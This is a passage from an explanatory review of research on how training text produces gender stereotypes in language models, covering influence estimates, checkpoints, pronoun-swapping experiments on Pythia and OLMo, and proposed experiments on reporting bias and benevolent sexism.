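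The figure of 0.07% partly reflects a weakness of the WEAT. The score averages over short word lists that include rare words such as "hers" and "astronomy". A rare word's vector depends on few counts, so a handful of articles can move it a long way, and many of the most influential articles contained one of these two words. This weakness does not fully explain the result, because removing the top 10,000 articles also shifted the science and arts words along a gender direction.

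Estimates of this kind are much harder to make for a language model, which may have billions of numbers to adjust. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) traces one stereotyped answer from the model dolly-v2-3b back to documents in the Pile, a large public corpus of English text. This demonstrates the method, but one answer can't show what kind of text usually produces stereotypes. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that such methods are sometimes no better than a keyword search at finding relevant documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete picture, and that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

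### Watching a bias develop

Researchers can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and measure the bias in each. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) did this with a small model trained on English Wikipedia. The model's representation of gender went through distinct phases, and the model came to represent female and male gender differently. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias in BERT and RoBERTa went up and down during training. A comparison of bias in two models can therefore depend on when their developers stopped training them.

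Checkpoints show when a bias appears, which can rule out some causes. When prompts stated a person's gender, the OLMo 3 base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Gadhia and colleagues found that later training made the stories about men much more varied but had little lasting effect on those about women, so the stories about men ended up more varied. This reversal came from the later training, not the original corpus.

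### Swapping the gender words

The best-known way to change the text is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training sentence with its gender words swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives an example in which the model trains on both "the guy programmed at his computer" and its swapped copy, "the woman programmed at her computer".

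Suppose "attractive" occurs 90 times near "she" and 10 times near "he". The swapped copies add 10 occurrences near "she" and 90 near "he", so the word now occurs 100 times near each. The same happens to every word, so PMI no longer differs between "she" and "he".

Mechanical swapping also produces nonsense. "She gave birth to a son" becomes "He gave birth to a daughter", and "She was the first woman in Congress" becomes "He was the first man in Congress". Developers can list exceptions, but someone has to decide which differences between men and women are facts to keep and which are stereotypes to remove. English pronouns are also hard to swap, because "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". Nadkarni and colleagues needed a parser to tell these cases apart.

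The 2025 study trained several models further on news sentences that paired a gendered pronoun or name with an occupation, along with copies that swapped the gender. In one version of BERT, a score for the preference between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. But the training sentences covered the same 60 occupations as the test, so the result doesn't show whether the model also became less biased about anything else.

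In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner experiment by repeating part of the original training. Pythia is a family of models whose developers published the training text and its order. The researchers went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (words or parts of words) before the end of training and repeated that last 7% with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the text. They did this with four models, of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also repeated the last 21% of training for one of them.

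All four models became less stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs and on WinoBias, which tests how models link pronouns to jobs. On WinoBias, the largest model switched from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. The models' general ability to predict text hardly declined. Pronouns in the corpus are therefore a cause of this bias, and changing them for a fairly small share of the training was enough to alter it.

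However, the swap went in only one direction, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret. A model that had learned to prefer "she" everywhere would choose the unexpected pronoun for carpenters and the stereotyped one for nurses. If a test has equal numbers of men's and women's jobs, that model scores 50%, the same as a model with no stereotypes. A general shift towards "she" could explain much of the improvement, though not the largest model's move past 50%.

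Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by treating men's and women's jobs separately. For two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they identified the jobs that each model associated with men or with women. They changed all the pronouns to female in documents mentioning the men's jobs, and to male in documents mentioning the women's jobs. Because even identical training runs gave slightly different results, they repeated a short stretch of early training three times on the altered text and compared the results with repeated runs on the original. The gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences shrank in both models and for both groups of jobs.

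This is the best evidence that pronouns near a job title help cause a model's stereotype about the job. But it covers only an early stage of training, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would last. Also, the pronouns only had to be in the same document as the job title, so many must have referred to someone else.

A parallel experiment by the same group suggests that such associations have several sources. The researchers tried to stop a model learning facts such as the capital of France by replacing recent training documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a simple baseline. It fell to the baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either word (17% to 44% of the text). If stereotypes work the same way, editing the obvious sentences will weaken but not remove them.

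### What swapping does to each habit of writing

Swapping works well against reporting bias that affects one sex more than the other. For example, adding swapped copies of the Reddit comments would make "male nurse" and "female nurse" equally frequent. Swapping can also fill some gaps. If novelists call women kind but seldom say so of men, the copies add descriptions of kind men.

Swapping gendered words can't supply what writers leave out about both sexes. Hardly anyone needs to write that most nurses are women, and swapping doesn't add that sentence. It also removes the indirect evidence, because half the nurses with a known gender in the new corpus are men. A model trained on that corpus might treat two job applicants more equally but answer less accurately when asked who works in nursing. Filling this gap takes new text, such as the fuller captions people wrote when researchers asked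 for them.

Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training text balances the praise in benevolent sexism without removing it. Men are then described as "attractive" as often as women, so compliments on looks would no longer weaken women's link with "professional" relative to men's. But "Women should be cherished and protected by men" stays in the corpus alongside its swapped copy. A model trained on both might treat the sexes alike and still describe women as delicate, which a test that only compares women with men would miss.

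The Pythia experiment changed even less, because it altered only pronouns. In a sentence about a "male nurse", the pronoun became "she" but the word "male" remained, and a speech about women's natural tenderness stayed mostly the same.

### Biases that don't match the counts

If models only copied associations between words and gender, they should show no preference in sentences without such associations. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this on 28 models in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* They scored each word by its PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he" in the Pile, and looked for sentences in which every word scored close to zero. They then compared the "he" and "she" versions of each sentence, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65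 times as probable as the other.

The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs, and 22 of the 28 preferred "he" in the example. Stricter limits on the words' scores made little difference. Neither model size nor removing duplicate documents from the training text had a consistent effect. Belem and colleagues looked for a hidden pattern in the sentences, found no obvious one, and suggested that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data.

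Part of the explanation may lie in their measure. Subtracting one PMI from the other cancels out how common "he" and "she" are overall. If a corpus contains "he" twice as often as "she", a word with a score of zero occurs near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that copied the corpus perfectly would make "he" twice as probable in a sentence of such words, and would count as biased on the test. That bias would still come from the text, but because of its overall shortage of women rather than any particular word.

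That can't explain all the results, because some models leaned the other way. On the short sentences that ChatGPT wrote for the test, the share of pairs in which MPT 30B favoured "she" was 58 percentage points higher than the share in which it favoured "he". Mixtral favoured "he" by 52 points. The largest Pythia model favoured "she" by 21 points when trained on the Pile, and by 49 when trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. On the WinoBias sentences with few gendered words, though, all the larger models favoured "he" by more than 40 points. So models seem to favour "he" in sentences about jobs, while their preferences in other sentences may depend on details of training or on chance. Training the same model several times from different random numbers would help to separate the effects of training details from chance.

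In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) distinguish how often each gendered form of a word appears in the training data from the corpus's overall gender imbalance. They studied models that translate recorded English into Spanish, French and Italian. An English speaker who says "I have become a student" doesn't reveal their gender in words, but an Italian translation must use *diventata* for a woman or *diventato* for a man. For each term that varies this way, the researchers checked which form was more common in the training data. The table gives the results for their more accurate model.

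| Language | Feminine translations where the masculine form was more common in training | Masculine translations where the masculine form was more common in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88% | 91% |
| French | 86% | 92% |
| Italian | 92% | 94% |

A model that gave each term its usual gender would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The columns are nearly equal, so a term's usual gender had almost no effect on which form the model chose. The masculine form was more common for about nine in ten terms, which makes the high figures in the first column less surprising.

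The model mostly used the speaker's voice and chose the right form for 77–81% of the feminine terms, so the voice was better evidence than the counts it ignored. When Conti and colleagues removed the sound, leaving only what the model had learned about the target language, it gave masculine forms an average probability of 74–81%, compared with their average share of 68–71% in the training data. The text did produce a bias, but it was a general preference for masculine forms that was stronger than the one in the data.

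The two studies show that counting gender words near a particular term is a poor way to predict a model's behaviour, not that stereotypes come from somewhere other than text. A model can also learn how common each gender is overall, exaggerate the difference, and disregard it when a better clue is available. A developer who balanced the pronouns for a list of jobs but left the rest of the corpus mostly about men would probably still get a model that defaults to "he".

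### The experiments that would separate the two habits

These experiments swapped pronouns and other gender words, or removed whole documents, which changes many things at once. None of them changed only benevolent sexism or only what writers leave unsaid. They therefore show that the training text causes stereotypes about jobs, science and the arts, but not that benevolent sexism or reporting bias does.

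A test of reporting bias could change how often the text marks people's gender, as in "male nurse", without changing the gender of the people it describes. In the Reddit comments, deleting "male" from about 93% of the "male nurse" phrases would make the text mark male and female nurses at the same rate. Researchers would delete the word only where a "he" or a man's name remained, so that the text still showed as many men in nursing. If marking weakens the stereotype, a model trained on the edited text should associate nurses with women more strongly. The association should be weaker if marking instead reinforces the idea that an ordinary nurse is a woman.

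For benevolent sexism, researchers could replace passages that praise women as pure, delicate or in need of protection with neutral passages about women of the same length. They would do the same to hostile passages in a second version of the corpus, and to random passages about women in a third, which would show the effect of editing alone. Compliments on looks would need their own version, since they are not clearly benevolent sexism. The researchers would then train a model on each version and compare how the models complete "She is very", what they write in reference letters and whom they blame in conflicts. They should test the base models before any later training, which could hide the differences or add new ones.

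Studying how training text affects a model is less expensive than it was. OLMo's training text and checkpoints are public, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using very small models to study changes to training text with less compute. But a small model may not learn anything as subtle as condescension, so researchers would need to check a negative result on a larger one.

Finding the benevolently sexist passages would be harder. An edit based on labels as unreliable as those for the parliamentary speeches would leave much of the benevolent sexism in the corpus. If the model then behaved as before, researchers couldn't tell whether benevolent sexism has no effect or too much of it remained. They could instead add known amounts of benevolently sexist text to a corpus and check whether the model's descriptions of women change in proportion.
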